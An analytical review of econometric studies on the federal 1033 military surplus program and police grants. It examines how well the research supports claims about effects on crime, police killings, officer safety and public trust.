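The method assumes that distance makes a real difference to what departments acquire, which researchers can check in the data. It also assumes that distance has no other connection to changes in crime, which they can only argue for.

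Even a sound estimate describes only the departments whose decisions depend on distance. Distance raises the later costs that a department weighs against a free item's value, but a department that badly needs a truck will take one from anywhere, and one with no use for a truck will not take it even from next door. Because the estimate shows only what equipment does for the departments in between, it is useful for judging whether to make the program slightly easier to use, but less useful for judging whether to abolish it.

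*Peacekeeping Force* (Harris, Park and colleagues 2017), one of the two papers the Justice Department cited, used this approach. The same four economists and a fifth explained the reasoning in *Flypaper or Attractive Recycling?* (Bruce, Carruthers and colleagues 2017), a working paper on police budgets. Most items passed through one of 18 storage sites, and a department had 14 days to claim an item and 21 days to collect it. DLA had placed most of the sites by the 1970s to keep its own costs down, without regard to local crime. National events determined how much was available. Supplies of surplus rifles jumped in 2006, when the M4 replaced the M16 as the standard Army and Marine Corps weapon, and rose again as troops left Iraq and Afghanistan. Distance from a site should matter most in the years when there is the most to collect, so the economists multiplied distance by supply.

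They also used land area, because DLA told them it favored jurisdictions with more ground to cover, particularly when allocating vehicles. In the budget paper, land area strongly predicted deliveries, but distance was not a statistically significant predictor once land area was included. That weakens the case, because large counties are often rural and western, and their crime rates may follow different trends for reasons unrelated to surplus.

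One result is implausibly large, which is another reason for caution. With these instruments, Bruce and colleagues estimate that 1 percent more surplus raises a county's police spending by 0.53 percent the following year. The average county in their data received about 8 cents' worth of equipment per resident and spent just over $90 per resident on police, so the estimate implies that an extra tenth of a cent of equipment per resident leads to about 50 cents of extra spending. Surplus may well lead a county to spend more on garages and ammunition, but not on that scale.

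### The two papers behind the 2017 decision

Harris and colleagues used yearly county data and citizen complaint records they collected by hand to study the effects of tactical weapons, optics and vehicles. They found that the equipment reduced complaints and assaults on officers, increased drug arrests and did not increase the number of offenders killed. They also found reductions in robbery, assault and vehicle theft, which Bove and Gavrilova describe as larger than the reductions in their own study.

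Bove and Gavrilova used a different instrument, with data on more than 176,000 transfers to about 8,000 agencies between 2006 and 2012. When the military spends heavily, it later has more surplus, and more of it goes to counties that often take part in the program than to those that rarely do. So they multiplied the previous year's military spending by the share of the seven years in which a county had received anything. In effect, they tested whether crime fell more in frequent recipients than in rare ones after years of high military spending.

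It did. The table gives their estimates of what happens when the value of a county's equipment rises by 10 percent.

| Crime | Change per 100,000 residents | Change relative to the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | −0.6 | −1.5% |
| Vehicle theft | −1.2 | −0.9% |
| Assault | −0.5 | −0.3% |
| Larceny | −2.7 | −0.2% |
| Burglary | −0.9 | −0.1% |
| Homicide | No detectable change | |
| All of these | −5.9 | −0.2% |

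Arrests did not rise, so Bove and Gavrilova concluded that the equipment works by deterrence, with people committing fewer crimes when they see better-equipped police. The result held when they used American war deaths instead of military spending, when they allowed each county its own crime trend, and when they dropped the most frequent recipients.

Bove and Gavrilova's breakdown by type of equipment fits that explanation badly. The largest reduction came from a leftover category that includes office supplies, furniture and plumbing items, where a 10 percent increase was associated with almost seven fewer crimes per 100,000 residents. They suggest that office equipment may free officers to patrol. Their method may instead have picked up something else about counties that use the program often. A county with 30 police agencies is more likely than a county with two to have at least one recipient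 in any year, so frequent recipients probably include many metropolitan counties, where crime may have been falling for other reasons. The method also predicted deliveries of weapons poorly, so the results are weak evidence about the items people argue about most.

Bove and Gavrilova measured equipment on a logarithmic scale, so their formula predicts the same effect for equal percentage increases. In most years, most counties received nothing. According to the formula, a county that goes from nothing to $1,000 worth of equipment should see about 410 fewer crimes per 100,000 residents, a sixth of the average rate. That is three times the predicted reduction from raising a county's equipment from $58,000 to $580,000. So little equipment cannot plausibly reduce crime that much, which suggests that the estimate partly reflects which kinds of counties start taking part.

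Bove and Gavrilova also calculated that the program's benefits far exceed its costs. A 10 percent increase in equipment costs about $5,800 for the average county, and they value the crimes it prevents at about $112,000. The crime figures are per 100,000 residents, however, so a county of 25,000 would get about a quarter of that benefit. The average of $58,000 per county is also unreliable, because one county in one year received $153 million worth, 15 percent of all the equipment in the data. And the costs leave out fuel, repairs and training. Bruce and colleagues found, without the instruments, that each dollar of surplus equipment went with about $1.35 in extra county police spending the next year, although the estimate was imprecise. Even with that spending included, benefits would still far exceed costs if the crime estimate were right.

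They acknowledge one cost that they could not measure: the possibility that military equipment makes police more aggressive and sets residents against them.

The Justice Department used both papers in a background brief, according to the American Economic Association, which published them. Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, told a police union conference that studies had shown the equipment reduced crime, assaults on officers and complaints. In Good Authority, Eldes and Lowande call this an accurate summary of the research but consider the underlying data flawed.

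Matthew Harris was more cautious than Sessions. In Mccoy (2017), *Study finds tactical gear does not cause police to be more aggressive*, he called the paper "not a referendum on police militarization," since it covered only one factor among many, including hiring, training and leadership. He also said that the data was quite limited in places and that the public needed better information about what police acquire. He made these comments in the week the limits ended, three years before critics published their own analyses. Neither team appears to have answered the critics in print.

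### How a county total can credit the wrong department

The list that journalists obtained in 2014 grouped equipment by county, and both papers measured crime by county as well. A county can contain a large city, a dozen suburbs and a sheriff's office, each with its own police. Suppose that only the suburb in this invented county receives an armored truck:

| | Residents | Crimes before | Crimes after | Change | Surplus received |
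|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 80,000 | 4,000 | 3,600 | −10% | None |
| Suburb | 20,000 | 400 | 420 | +5% | Armored truck |
| Whole county | 100,000 | 4,400 | 4,020 | −9% | Armored truck |

Crime rose in the only place that had the truck, but a researcher with only the bottom row sees a county that received a truck and had 380 fewer crimes. If a neighboring county received nothing and its crime rate stayed flat, the truck appears to have cut crime by 9 percent. Drawing a conclusion about a single agency from a county total is called the ecological fallacy.

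One such county would not bias a national study, since errors in other counties might offset it. But the results would be biased if suburbs tended to request equipment in the same places and years in which crime was falling in the central city.

Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, tested whether this mattered. They reran the earlier analyses on the 2014 list and got the published results, so the 2017 papers contained no simple calculation error. But when they used newer records that identified each agency, they found no decline in violent or nonviolent crime where departments received equipment.

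The two sets of records were also inconsistent. According to LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020), the 2014 list showed some counties with weapons that did not appear in the 2018 records, while other counties appeared only in the later set. Equipment that departments had returned may explain some of the differences.

Gunderson and colleagues changed both the quality of the data and the level of analysis, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Their failure to find a reduction also doesn't show that there is none. Crime in a small town can easily jump by 20 percent from one year to the next, which would make an effect as small as Bove and Gavrilova's 0.2 percent very hard to detect. Still, the Justice Department had offered the reduction as a reason for lifting the limits, and its evidence did not hold up with better data. Tom Clark, one of the authors, concluded in Emory University's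 account of the work that nobody can justify the program on the grounds that it reduces crime.

### What happened when the equipment went back

Kenneth Lowande studied departments that lost equipment in the 2015 recall, which took certain items from several hundred departments at about the same time. Because Washington ordered the recall, chiefs' responses to local crime could not explain which departments lost which items.

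*Police demilitarization and violent crime* uses a method called difference-in-differences, which here compares the change in crime in departments that lost equipment with the change in departments that kept similar equipment. If violent crime rose from 400 to 410 per 100,000 residents in the first group, that alone would not show that the recall did harm, because crime may have been rising everywhere. If the rate in the second group also rose by 10, from 380 to 390, the estimated effect of the recall is zero. The comparison is fair if crime would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the recall. Mummolo considers that credible because nearly all departments complied and because the rules exempted others for arbitrary reasons that had little to do with policing.

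Lowande found negligible or undetectable effects on violent crime and on officer safety, measured by deaths and assaults. He also concluded from the archived inventories that earlier studies had missed most of the variation in what departments held.

The recall was a narrow test, however, because most of the recalled items were bayonets, which are unlikely to deter robbers. The tracked armored vehicles were the recalled items most likely to have affected anyone's safety, but departments kept their rifles and wheeled armored trucks, and could often use a wheeled truck for the same job. An armored vehicle might also save an officer's life in a standoff that happens once in ten years, and a few years of statistics from a few hundred departments would probably not show that.

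Lowande limits his conclusion to federal reforms of similar scale. The recall does not show what would happen if the Defense Department took back every rifle and mine-resistant truck it has lent. But it is a good test of the limits that the Trump administration lifted in 2017. Although Sessions warned that those limits put public safety at risk, there was no sign of this in the departments that had complied with them.

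### Why Masera still finds a reduction

*Violent Crime and the Overmilitarization of US Policing* (Masera 2021) finds that surplus equipment reduces violent crime, and its estimate is 20 times larger than earlier ones. It uses data on individual departments, so it avoids the ecological fallacy of inferring effects on departments from aggregated data.

Masera improved on the distance method by comparing departments that were equally far from a military base but at different distances from a 1033 storage site. He did this because storage sites are on or near bases, and towns near bases differ from other towns. He used the same design in *Police safety, killings by the police, and the militarization* (2021), where he explains that the departments he compared had similar levels and trends in many respects before the withdrawals from Iraq and Afghanistan. He counts 69 storage sites in the contiguous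 United States, while Harris and his colleagues count 18, so a department that was far from a site by one measure may have been close by the other.

Gunderson and colleagues did not test this design. They applied the methods of the 2017 papers to better records, whereas Masera changed the method. Masera's data end in 2014, before the recall that Lowande studied, and that recall covered only bayonets and a few vehicles, not everything departments had received. All three sets of results could be correct. Large deliveries to departments near the storage sites might have reduced crime even though taking away a few items later had no effect on it.

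Poor inventories cannot explain Masera's whole result, though they are the obvious objection because he estimated each department's stock by adding up past deliveries. He first tests whether violent crime fell more near storage sites than near other bases, which requires only crime reports and a map. The inventories matter only in the next step, when he divides the difference in crime by the difference in equipment.

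Errors in that step can make an effect look too large. In the earlier example, the departments near a storage site had $20,000 more equipment each and 10 fewer crimes per 100,000 residents. If the records missed half of all equipment, the difference would appear to be only $10,000, and the estimated effect per dollar would double. Missing records, and equipment that departments bought elsewhere because they already had surplus, could therefore have inflated Masera's estimate.

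To explain why the study finds any reduction in crime, a skeptic has to identify something else that changed near the storage sites after 2010. For example, more troops came home to some bases than to others, which could have changed the local economy and the number of young men in town. Similar trends before the withdrawals make such a difference less likely, but they cannot rule out one that the withdrawals themselves caused.

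The size of Masera's estimate is a reason to doubt it. Bove and Gavrilova's figures imply that 10 percent more equipment lowers assaults by about 0.3 percent. An effect twenty times as large, like Masera's, would be about 5 percent. Bove and Gavrilova cite a study of federal hiring grants by Evans and Owens (2007), which found that 10 percent more police officers lowers various crimes by between 2.6 and 9.9 percent. For an average county of 97,000 people, 10 percent more officers might mean 20 new salaries, while 10 percent more surplus would mean $5,800 worth of used equipment. Masera measures equipment differently, so the conversion is rough, but it would be surprising if the two reduced crime by similar amounts.

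Masera's estimates also changed between drafts. An earlier version, *Bringing War Home* (Masera 2016), attributed 60 percent of the fall in violent crime since 2007 to the equipment, and more than a third of that effect to displacement. The published paper puts the displacement share at a quarter. Revision is normal, but a designer should not treat either number as precise.

Displacement means that some crime moves to neighboring areas instead of stopping. By the published estimate, about 25 of every 100 violent crimes that a town appears to prevent happen next door instead. The town's police chief has no reason to count those 25, so Masera argues that departments take more equipment than is good for the region. The neighboring department then has a reason to request equipment too, because its own crime has risen. The federal government supplies both departments, so it should count only the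 75 crimes that were prevented overall.

Displacement also matters to the dispute over county data, because a county's total does not change when crime moves from one of its towns to another. A study that uses county figures can credit the wrong department, but it will not count this displaced crime as prevented. A careful study would identify each department and check what happened to crime in neighboring towns.

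### Evidence that does not rely on surplus records

Mummolo (2018), in *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime*, avoided relying on the inventories by measuring militarization through SWAT (special weapons and tactics) teams, which are heavily armed police units. He found no evidence that they reduce crime or make officers safer. This matches the results of Gunderson and Lowande, which is somewhat reassuring because he used different data. But a SWAT team includes training, tactics and people as well as equipment, so his study does not isolate the effect of free equipment.

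Two recent studies from Latin America show that the effect of military methods on crime may depend heavily on how police use them. In *A New Path to Police Reform?*, Mancha, Weintraub and Monteiro (2025) found that homicides and property crime fell sharply where a militarized motorcycle squad operated in the Brazilian state of Ceará. Because arrests fell too, they attribute the decline to deterrence. In Cali, Colombia, Blair and Weintraub (2024) found little or no evidence that military patrols reduced crime during the program, and some sign that crime got worse after it ended. Residents there also reported more human rights abuses, mostly by police officers rather than soldiers.

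Both programs put more armed people on the street, which the 1033 program does not do, so a sheriff who keeps a surplus truck in a garage cannot expect the same effect on crime. The Brazilian result somewhat supports the idea that visible force deters crime, but it comes from a specialized squad in a state with far more violence than most American counties.

Blair and Weintraub could answer their question more directly than the American researchers because the patrols in Cali were part of a randomized experiment. LESO could cheaply run a similar test by drawing lots when several eligible departments want the same armored truck, then tracking crime and officer injuries among the winners, the losers and their neighbors. The losers would have wanted the truck as much as the winners did, so researchers would not need to use distance or military spending to make the groups comparable. The test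 would need several hundred draws to detect a modest effect, and LESO would have to record what the losing departments bought for themselves.

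## Measuring the effect on police killings, officer safety and public trust

Besides any effect on crime, surplus equipment may change how often police kill people, how often officers get hurt and how much residents trust the police. Researchers disagree about most of these effects, partly because they use different counts of police killings.

### Counting the people police kill

The federal government has no reliable count of police killings. The FBI collects reports of killings that police consider justified, but agencies send them voluntarily. Finch, Beck and colleagues (2019) found in *Using Crowd-Sourced Data to Explore Police-Related-Deaths* that only about 750 of nearly 18,000 agencies send them. The Justice Department ran a separate count of deaths during arrests, but its statisticians concluded that it missed about half of them from 2003 to 2009. Death certificates are no better.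 As Masera points out, they identify a police killing only if whoever completes the certificate mentions it, and the published figures are grouped by where the victim lived, so researchers can't match them to a police department.

These gaps would bias the results less if they were random, but a department can decline to report in the years when it has killed the most people. If departments with more equipment did that, official figures could hide a real effect of the equipment on killings.

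The two 2017 papers behind the Justice Department's decision, by Bove and Gavrilova and by Harris and his colleagues, both found no effect on the number of suspects killed, but the source of their data on these deaths is unclear. *Fatal outcomes of militarization*, by Koslicki, Willits and Brooks, reports that Bove and Gavrilova say they took the figures from the FBI's file on officers killed and assaulted, which has no data on dead suspects. Harris and his colleagues say they got their figures from Bove and Gavrilova.

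Most later researchers use Fatal Encounters, a database started by the journalist D. Brian Burghart. Volunteers and paid researchers compile it from news reports and public records, and they name the agency involved in each death. It lists 23,578 deaths from 2000 to 2017. To test it, Finch and colleagues asked 328 agencies in 11 states for their records, and 246 replied. The database had every death they reported in nine of the states and was missing one in Connecticut and eight in Florida. Burghart is a coauthor of the study, so the test is not fully independent, but the agencies' own records are a fair check.

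The database is deliberately broad and includes 4,752 deaths in vehicle pursuits and 2,261 suicides, so a researcher who counts every entry will count the death of a driver who crashed while fleeing as a police killing. Old news stories also disappear from the internet, and some of the rise from 817 deaths in 2000 to 1,751 in 2017 may reflect better coverage. Definitions still differ widely between studies, according to a 2026 review, *Mapping definitions and measures of police violence in health literature*.

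### Comparing counties and departments

In February 2021, Portland resident Cole (2021) urged Oregon legislators to pass a bill on police acquisition of military equipment. She told them that agencies with more valuable military equipment are likely to kill more people, and she attached the research.

The earliest study she cited on this point was *Militarization and police violence* (Delehanty, Mewhirter and colleagues, 2017). It used data from Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire for 2006 to 2014, because Fatal Encounters was complete for only those states at the time. It related the number of people police killed in each county to the value of surplus that agencies there had received the year before, accounting for population, income, violent crime, drug use and the size of the Black population. The expected number of killings was 0.287 a year in a county that received nothing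 and 0.656 in one that received the most, an increase of 129 percent. In Route Fifty's *Police with Lots of Military Gear Kill Civilians More Often* (2020), one of the researchers also described this as a finding about departments, although the study compared counties.

Their formula uses the logarithm of the dollar value, as Bove and Gavrilova's does, and has the same weakness. If a county with no equipment counts as having $1 worth, the published coefficient of 0.055 implies that going from nothing to $50,000 raises killings by about 81 percent, while going from there to the maximum, about $3.4 million, adds only another 26 percent. A modest delivery, perhaps of boots and furniture, cannot plausibly make police that much more dangerous. Counties that take part probably differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

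Sheriffs may also request equipment because they expect violence. To check for this, Delehanty and colleagues counted the dogs that police killed, reasoning that agencies don't think about pets when they order military equipment. Expected dog deaths rose from 0.009 to 0.161 per county per year between the lowest and highest levels of equipment. But a department that plans more drug raids will both want equipment and meet more dogs. The result also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

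In *Police Militarization and the Use of Lethal Force*, Lawson (2019) compared individual agencies in all 50 states from late 2014 to late 2016. DLA had saved every quarterly inventory for that period, so he did not have to reconstruct what agencies held. Agencies with more valuable equipment killed more people in the following quarter.

The average agency held about $64,000 worth of equipment, which by Lawson's coefficient is associated with only about half a percent more killings than holding none. He predicts one death a quarter for an agency with $3.75 million worth, two at $5 million and four at $7.5 million, but only about one observation in 200 reaches $4 million. These predictions also rise much faster than his coefficients imply, since going from $3.75 million to $5 million should raise expected deaths by at most 25%. Big-city forces such as Houston's are among those with the most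 equipment, so the predictions probably reflect city size as well.

Lawson treats the equipment as a sign of how militarized a department's outlook is, rather than arguing that it causes the deaths. He told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that "most officers never get to use any of that stuff anyway." If he is right, taking the equipment back would save few lives unless the outlook changed too. Delehanty and colleagues, however, concluded that a recall should reduce killings.

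Koslicki, Willits and Brooks used cleaned data on municipal police and transfers from 2011 to 2014. They found that killings were associated with the number of items a department received but not with their cost. Lawson found an association with the items' value but not their number. The studies cover different years, but a robust effect should not depend so much on the choice of measure, because departments with more items usually have more valuable holdings.

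The link between equipment transfers and killings disappeared when Koslicki and her coauthors split the departments by size. Large departments acquire more items and kill more people because they have more officers and serve more residents, and controlling for size may not fully account for this. Splitting the sample also makes a modest real effect harder to detect, so the result weakens the case for a link but doesn't refute it. The Black share of the population predicted killings in every model except the one for small departments, whereas Lawson found no such association.

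### Where the figure of 64 deaths comes from

Departments choose their own equipment, and none of these studies solves the problem this creates. Masera tried to solve it by using the design of his crime study. He compared departments within 20 kilometers of a storage site with departments equally close to other bases. Once American forces began leaving Iraq and Afghanistan, the departments near storage sites acquired $1.76 more in equipment per resident, and fatal shootings by their officers rose more.

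Masera estimates that the equipment led to 64 more killings by firearm each year after 2010, or 8.4 percent of the total. That implies a total of about 760 a year (64 ÷ 0.084), of which about 700 would have happened anyway. Fatal Encounters records a higher average of 955 gunshot deaths a year from 2010 to 2014. But Masera studied only local agencies, and Jahn and Schwartz (2024), in *Who are the “police” in “police violence”?*, attribute 11 percent of deaths from 2013 to 2022 to state and federal agencies. That would explain about half of the gap, and later additions to the database may explain some of the rest.

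The margin of error is wide. Masera's standard error puts the yearly figure anywhere from about 8 to 120.

His two main results are also hard to reconcile. He finds that each extra dollar of equipment per resident adds 0.76 killings per million residents a year, which is 0.76 deaths for every $1 million of equipment, whatever the size of the town. Departments had received more than $1 billion worth by 2014, so the ratio implies more than 760 deaths that year, nearly every fatal shooting by local police. Masera's other result, 64 deaths, is far more believable, but he does not explain in the article how he got from one to the other. The ratio may hold only for departments whose decisions depend on distance, or he may have discounted older equipment. Either way, multiplying the ratio by the value of a planned transfer would not reliably predict deaths.

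The design assumes that, without the extra equipment, fatal shootings near storage sites and near other bases would have followed the same trend. Masera checked this in several ways. In 2009, departments near storage sites and those near other bases looked similar in population, crime and many other respects. When he assigned storage sites to bases at random, the effect disappeared.

His check on earlier trends in killings is less reassuring. Between 2007 and 2009, before the surplus arrived, fatal shootings rose faster near storage sites, by 0.67 if the figure is per million residents like his main results. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is half the size of the effect he attributes to the equipment (1.76 × 0.76, or about 1.3 per million). Killings are too rare in any one group of towns for the check to rule out an earlier trend of that size.

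The withdrawals could also violate the assumption, as they could in his crime study. Police departments often hire veterans, and some studies link combat to later violence. If more combat troops came home to the bases with storage sites, nearby departments might have hired more veterans at the same time as they got more equipment. Masera's estimate of the equipment's effect would then include the effect of the new hires.

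He also estimates that the equipment led to 12,440 more assaults on officers and 2,653 more injuries a year. The assault figure matches his statement that the equipment caused 15.9 percent of about 78,400 assaults. But he also says it caused 12.8 percent of about 12,700 injuries, which is roughly 1,600 rather than 2,653, so one of the published injury numbers must be wrong.

The estimates for officers are weaker in other ways too. They come from departments that serve about 60 percent of the population, and distance predicts equipment much less strongly in that group. Departments also report assaults on their own officers, so a better-managed department might both acquire more equipment and record more minor assaults. Masera estimates two extra killings of officers by suspects each year, on top of an average of 35, but the estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

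### Why the results conflict

| Study | What it compares | Killings by police | Harm to officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delehanty and colleagues | Counties in four states | More | Not tested |
| Lawson | Agencies in all states | More, with value of equipment | Not tested |
| *Fatal outcomes of militarization* | Municipal departments | Slightly more, with number of items; no link after splitting by size | Not tested |
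| Masera | Departments near two kinds of base | More | More assaults and injuries |
| Harris and colleagues | Counties | No change | Fewer assaults |
| Bove and Gavrilova | Counties | No change | No change |

The studies that use Fatal Encounters find more killings in at least some of their tests, and the two that do not use it find no change. Masera's tests indicate that the data explain only part of this disagreement. He reran the methods of both 2017 papers with Fatal Encounters and still found no effect. He then ran his own method with the FBI's figures, and the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Only his method and Fatal Encounters together produced a clear increase, and he attributes about half of the difference to each. Using departments instead of counties mattered little for killings but a great deal for assaults on officers.

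No study in the table finds that equipment reduces killings. Ajilore's study, which used a national survey of police agencies, comes closest, but it concerns less serious force. It found that departments that acquired military vehicles had fewer use-of-force incidents, while those with SWAT teams had more. Departments define and record such incidents differently, so the totals are harder to compare than counts of deaths.

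Lowande found that the 2015 recall had no detectable effect on officers' safety. This does not contradict Masera, because the recall took back mostly bayonets, while Masera's data cover all kinds of surplus.

Newer work has improved the records but has done less to settle the question. *1033 Program data for studying Policing and militarization*, written by the researchers who built the open database of transfers, states that "not much is known" about the program's effects. Nobody appears to have rerun Masera's test with a full set of quarterly inventories.

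### What SWAT teams do

Mummolo's study also shows what SWAT teams do. An unusual Maryland law, since expired, required every police agency in the state to report its SWAT deployments, which gave him records of about 8,200 over five years.

| Reason or outcome | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Search warrant | 91% |
| Barricaded suspect | 5% |
| Forced entry | 68% |
| Arrest | 64% |
| Police fired shots | 1.2% |
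| Injured a resident | 1.2% |
| Injured an officer | 0.4% |
| Killed a resident | 0.1% |

SWAT teams in Maryland mostly served search warrants, although people usually defend such teams by pointing to sieges and active shooters. The teams rarely killed anyone, but breaking down a door can frighten a household and damage its home even if nobody fires.

The teams also went more often to neighborhoods with more Black residents. Mummolo compared zip codes policed by three large agencies, in Baltimore, Prince George's County and Montgomery County, and controlled for crime, unemployment, education and income. A 10 percent higher Black share of the population, such as 22 percent instead of 20, was associated with 10.85 percent more deployments per resident. (He corrected the figure from 10.53 percent in 2021 after finding an error in his code.) The comparison cannot show why police sent the teams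 there, and the pattern was not statistically significant when he compared whole counties with similar controls.

To test whether SWAT teams make officers safer, Mummolo followed about 9,000 agencies nationwide through surveys in 2000, 2004 and 2008. About 29 percent gained or lost a team. When an agency acquired one, assaults on officers that caused no injury rose by 3.2 percent and violent crime by 6.5 percent, while officer deaths hardly changed. Neither increase remained statistically significant once he allowed each agency its own trend over time.

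In Maryland, where he could count deployments, a 10 percent increase in deployments was associated with changes of less than 1 percent in crime and in assaults on officers. Some versions of the analysis showed small declines in assaults when he gave larger agencies more weight. He therefore concludes that any benefit is small or absent.

### How equipment could lead to more deaths

Researchers offer several explanations for why police with more military equipment might kill more people:

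- **Deadlier mistakes.** An officer who misjudges a situation is more likely to kill someone if the officer has a rifle.
- **A change in culture.** Delehanty and colleagues argue that new equipment brings military training and language, and that officers then see force as the normal solution. Lawson adds that recruits learn from their leaders and older colleagues how much force is acceptable.
- **More raids.** A department with an armored truck and a trained team may use them for warrants that two officers could have served.
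- **Bolder officers.** Officers may take more risks because they feel protected.
- **Better-armed suspects.** Suspects may respond to military equipment by arming themselves more heavily or by attacking first.

Some of Masera's findings help distinguish between these explanations. Killings by firearm rose, but deaths from police vehicles, accidents and suicides did not. He takes the lack of a rise in accidents and suicides as tentative evidence that police did not carry out more operations overall. Assaults on officers rose during disturbance calls, robberies, burglaries and other arrests (which he considers largely drug-related), but not during traffic stops or while officers handled prisoners, where SWAT teams have little role.

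If Maryland is typical, extra SWAT deployments cannot explain all of the added deaths and injuries. Maryland's SWAT teams killed someone in about 0.11 percent of deployments, so 64 more deaths would require about 58,000 more deployments a year. Masera cites an estimate of at least 200 deployments a day nationwide, or 73,000 a year, so surplus equipment would have to be the cause of most of them. Officers were injured in 0.42 percent of Maryland's deployments, and at that rate 2,653 more injuries would require more than 600,000 deployments.

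Maryland's raids may be safer than most, and its figure rests on only about nine deaths. But most of the extra injuries would still have to happen on ordinary calls, where officers seldom use an armored truck. Either equipment changes how officers behave even when they leave it at the station, or Masera's method is capturing the effect of something besides equipment. The first explanation fits the argument about culture, but none of these studies measures attitudes before and after a department receives equipment. A survey of officers in departments about to receive rifles, and in similar departments whose requests failed, could test that explanation.

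### The case that equipment protects people

Police organizations argue that officers face suspects with increasingly powerful weapons and need comparable protection. Their case gained force in July 2016, when gunmen killed eight officers in Dallas and Baton Rouge. For this reason, the Fraternal Order of Police, the largest police union, opposed President Obama's limits. Defenders also argue that a show of force prevents violence, because suspects surrender when they see they cannot win.

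Police have put this kind of equipment to good use in emergencies. During the attack on the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in June 2016, police used an armored vehicle to break through a wall so that hostages could escape, and an officer's helmet stopped a bullet. In San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, officers used armored vehicles when they confronted two attackers who had killed 14 people. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, police in Texas used high-water trucks to rescue people from flooded homes.

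These cases show that armor and trucks can save lives, whatever their average effect on assaults. They are weaker evidence about the surplus program, because the armored vehicles in Orlando and San Bernardino were BearCats, a commercial model that departments buy with their own money or with grants. Successful rescues also get more attention than a raid that went badly because a department chose to force its way in. To weigh the rescues against such raids, a city would need a record of every time its police used the vehicle, including the times when nothing happened.

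Statistical evidence that the equipment protects officers is thin, but some exists for defensive items. Carriere and Encinosa (2017), in a paper that Cole included in her testimony, compared states month by month. They found fewer assaults on officers where police had stockpiled more armor and clothing, and no clear relationship for guns. Surveillance equipment, sonar and radar were associated with more assaults, and Carriere and Encinosa suggest that better information may lead officers into more dangerous operations.

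In her spoken testimony, Cole mentioned the increase in assaults and left out the finding on armor, though her written summary includes it. The results cover whole states, so they are even more open to the ecological fallacy than county figures. But they fit the common-sense idea that a vest protects its wearer without making anyone else less safe. A program designed to get the safety benefit with the least risk would prioritize helmets, vests and medical kits over rifles.

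### What residents think

Police depend on residents to report crimes and testify, so a loss of trust does practical harm even if nobody is injured. Mummolo tested the effect of police appearance in two survey experiments, one with 1,566 people recruited online and one with 4,465, including about 1,850 Black respondents.

All participants read the same mock news article about a police chief who wanted a larger budget. Each saw one of three randomly assigned photographs, which showed five officers in ordinary uniforms, in heavier gear, or in heavier gear with an armored vehicle. The caption always said the officers were standing guard at a local protest. Because only the photograph varied, differences between the groups' answers must come from what it showed.

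In the larger survey, the picture with the armored vehicle had these effects, on scales from 0 to 100:

- Respondents thought crime in the city was worse, by 2.2 points.
- Their wish for more police patrols in their own neighborhoods fell by 3.2 points.
- Their support for police funding nationally fell by about 2 points.
- Their confidence in the department in the article fell, but their confidence in police nationally did not change significantly.

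The smaller survey showed larger effects, with perceived crime up by 8 to 15 points. Even the pictures without a vehicle made a difference, but the larger survey did not replicate that result. The larger survey's lower estimates are therefore the better guide, although they measure the effect of a single photograph. Residents who see armored trucks in the news every month might react more strongly, or might get used to them.

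Black and white respondents reacted about equally. That surprised Mummolo because, among respondents who saw the ordinary uniforms, confidence in police was 21 points lower for Black respondents than for white respondents. He suggests that the same picture may remind Black respondents of discrimination and clash with what white respondents expect police to look like.

Some respondents wrote that a department with such equipment already seemed to have plenty of money, so not all of the lost support reflects distrust. A chief who accepts a free truck may therefore find it harder to persuade voters to pay for its fuel, repairs and training.

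## Judging what grant money changed

An auditor can at least use a surplus truck's serial number to check whether a sheriff still has it. But grant money goes into a budget with everything else, and a receipt for new radios does not show whether the city would have bought them anyway. Judging a grant requires finding out whether it added to what the city would have spent, whether the extra spending achieved the grant's purpose, and who bore the costs afterwards. Researchers have answered much of this for federal grants that pay for police officers, but very little for homeland security grants, which have cost far more.

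### Whether a grant adds anything

Suppose a city plans to hire ten officers with its own money and then wins a grant that pays for ten. The grant adds ten officers if the city hires twenty, but if the city hires only ten and spends its own money on a swimming pool, the grant has in effect paid for the pool. Grant officials call this supplanting, and federal rules generally forbid it. The rule is hard to enforce because an auditor would need to know what the city would have done without the grant.

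The argument over supplanting has mostly been about the Justice Department's COPS hiring program, which Congress created in 1994 to put 100,000 more officers on the street. The program normally paid 75 percent of a new officer's cost. According to The Heritage Foundation's *Do Community Oriented Policing Services Grants Affect Violent Crime Rates?*, an earlier foundation study of the hiring trend from 1975 to 1993 found that the grants may have added only 40,000 officers by 1998. A 2007 study by the economists Evans and Owens, which also measured the effect on crime, found that each funded position added about 0.7 officers to a force. By that estimate, about 30 percent of the funded positions went to officers whom cities would have employed anyway.

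The 2009 stimulus law made a cleaner test possible by raising the program's budget from less than $20 million a year to $1 billion. The COPS Office scored each application on the city's finances and crime, then funded the highest scorers first until the money ran out. The cutoff varied because each state had to get a minimum share and half the money had to go to places with more than 150,000 residents. *More COPS, Less Crime* (Mello 2018, a working paper published in a journal in 2019) compared 791 cities above the cutoff with about 3,500 below it.

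Police numbers rose slightly in the cities above the cutoff and fell sharply in the others, where the recession was shrinking budgets. The grant had prevented cuts in the winning cities. An auditor who looked only at one of those cities might have concluded that the grant did nothing, because the number of officers was almost the same before and after.

Mello's figures also allow a rough estimate of supplanting. The average grant paid for 1.7 officers per 10,000 residents. Compared with the other cities, winners had nearly one more officer per 10,000 residents in 2010, and 0.72 more on average from 2009 to 2014. So between 40 and 60 percent of the funded positions were additional. The lower figure probably understates the effect, because it includes years after many of the three-year grants had ended.

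Police spending per resident did not measurably rise in the winning cities, though Mello had budget data for only some of them. The average grant was about $10 per resident a year, and an increase that small would be easy to miss in noisy data. But some cities may have used the grant to replace some of their own spending.

### What federally funded officers did

Mello combined crimes into one measure by counting each violent crime as a loss of $67,794 to victims and each property crime as a loss of $4,064. In cities above the cutoff, police numbers rose by 3.2 percent and the cost of crime fell by 3.5 percent, relative to the other cities (Mello 2019). Each additional officer prevented about 1.9 robberies and 5.1 car thefts a year. The estimate of 0.11 murders prevented per officer is less certain.

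The winners were larger and poorer than the losers and had much more crime, so Mello compared changes instead of levels. Police numbers and crime had followed similar trends in both groups before 2009. When he kept only the 558 cities closest to the cutoff, where winning was largely luck, the estimates were nearly the same, though less precise.

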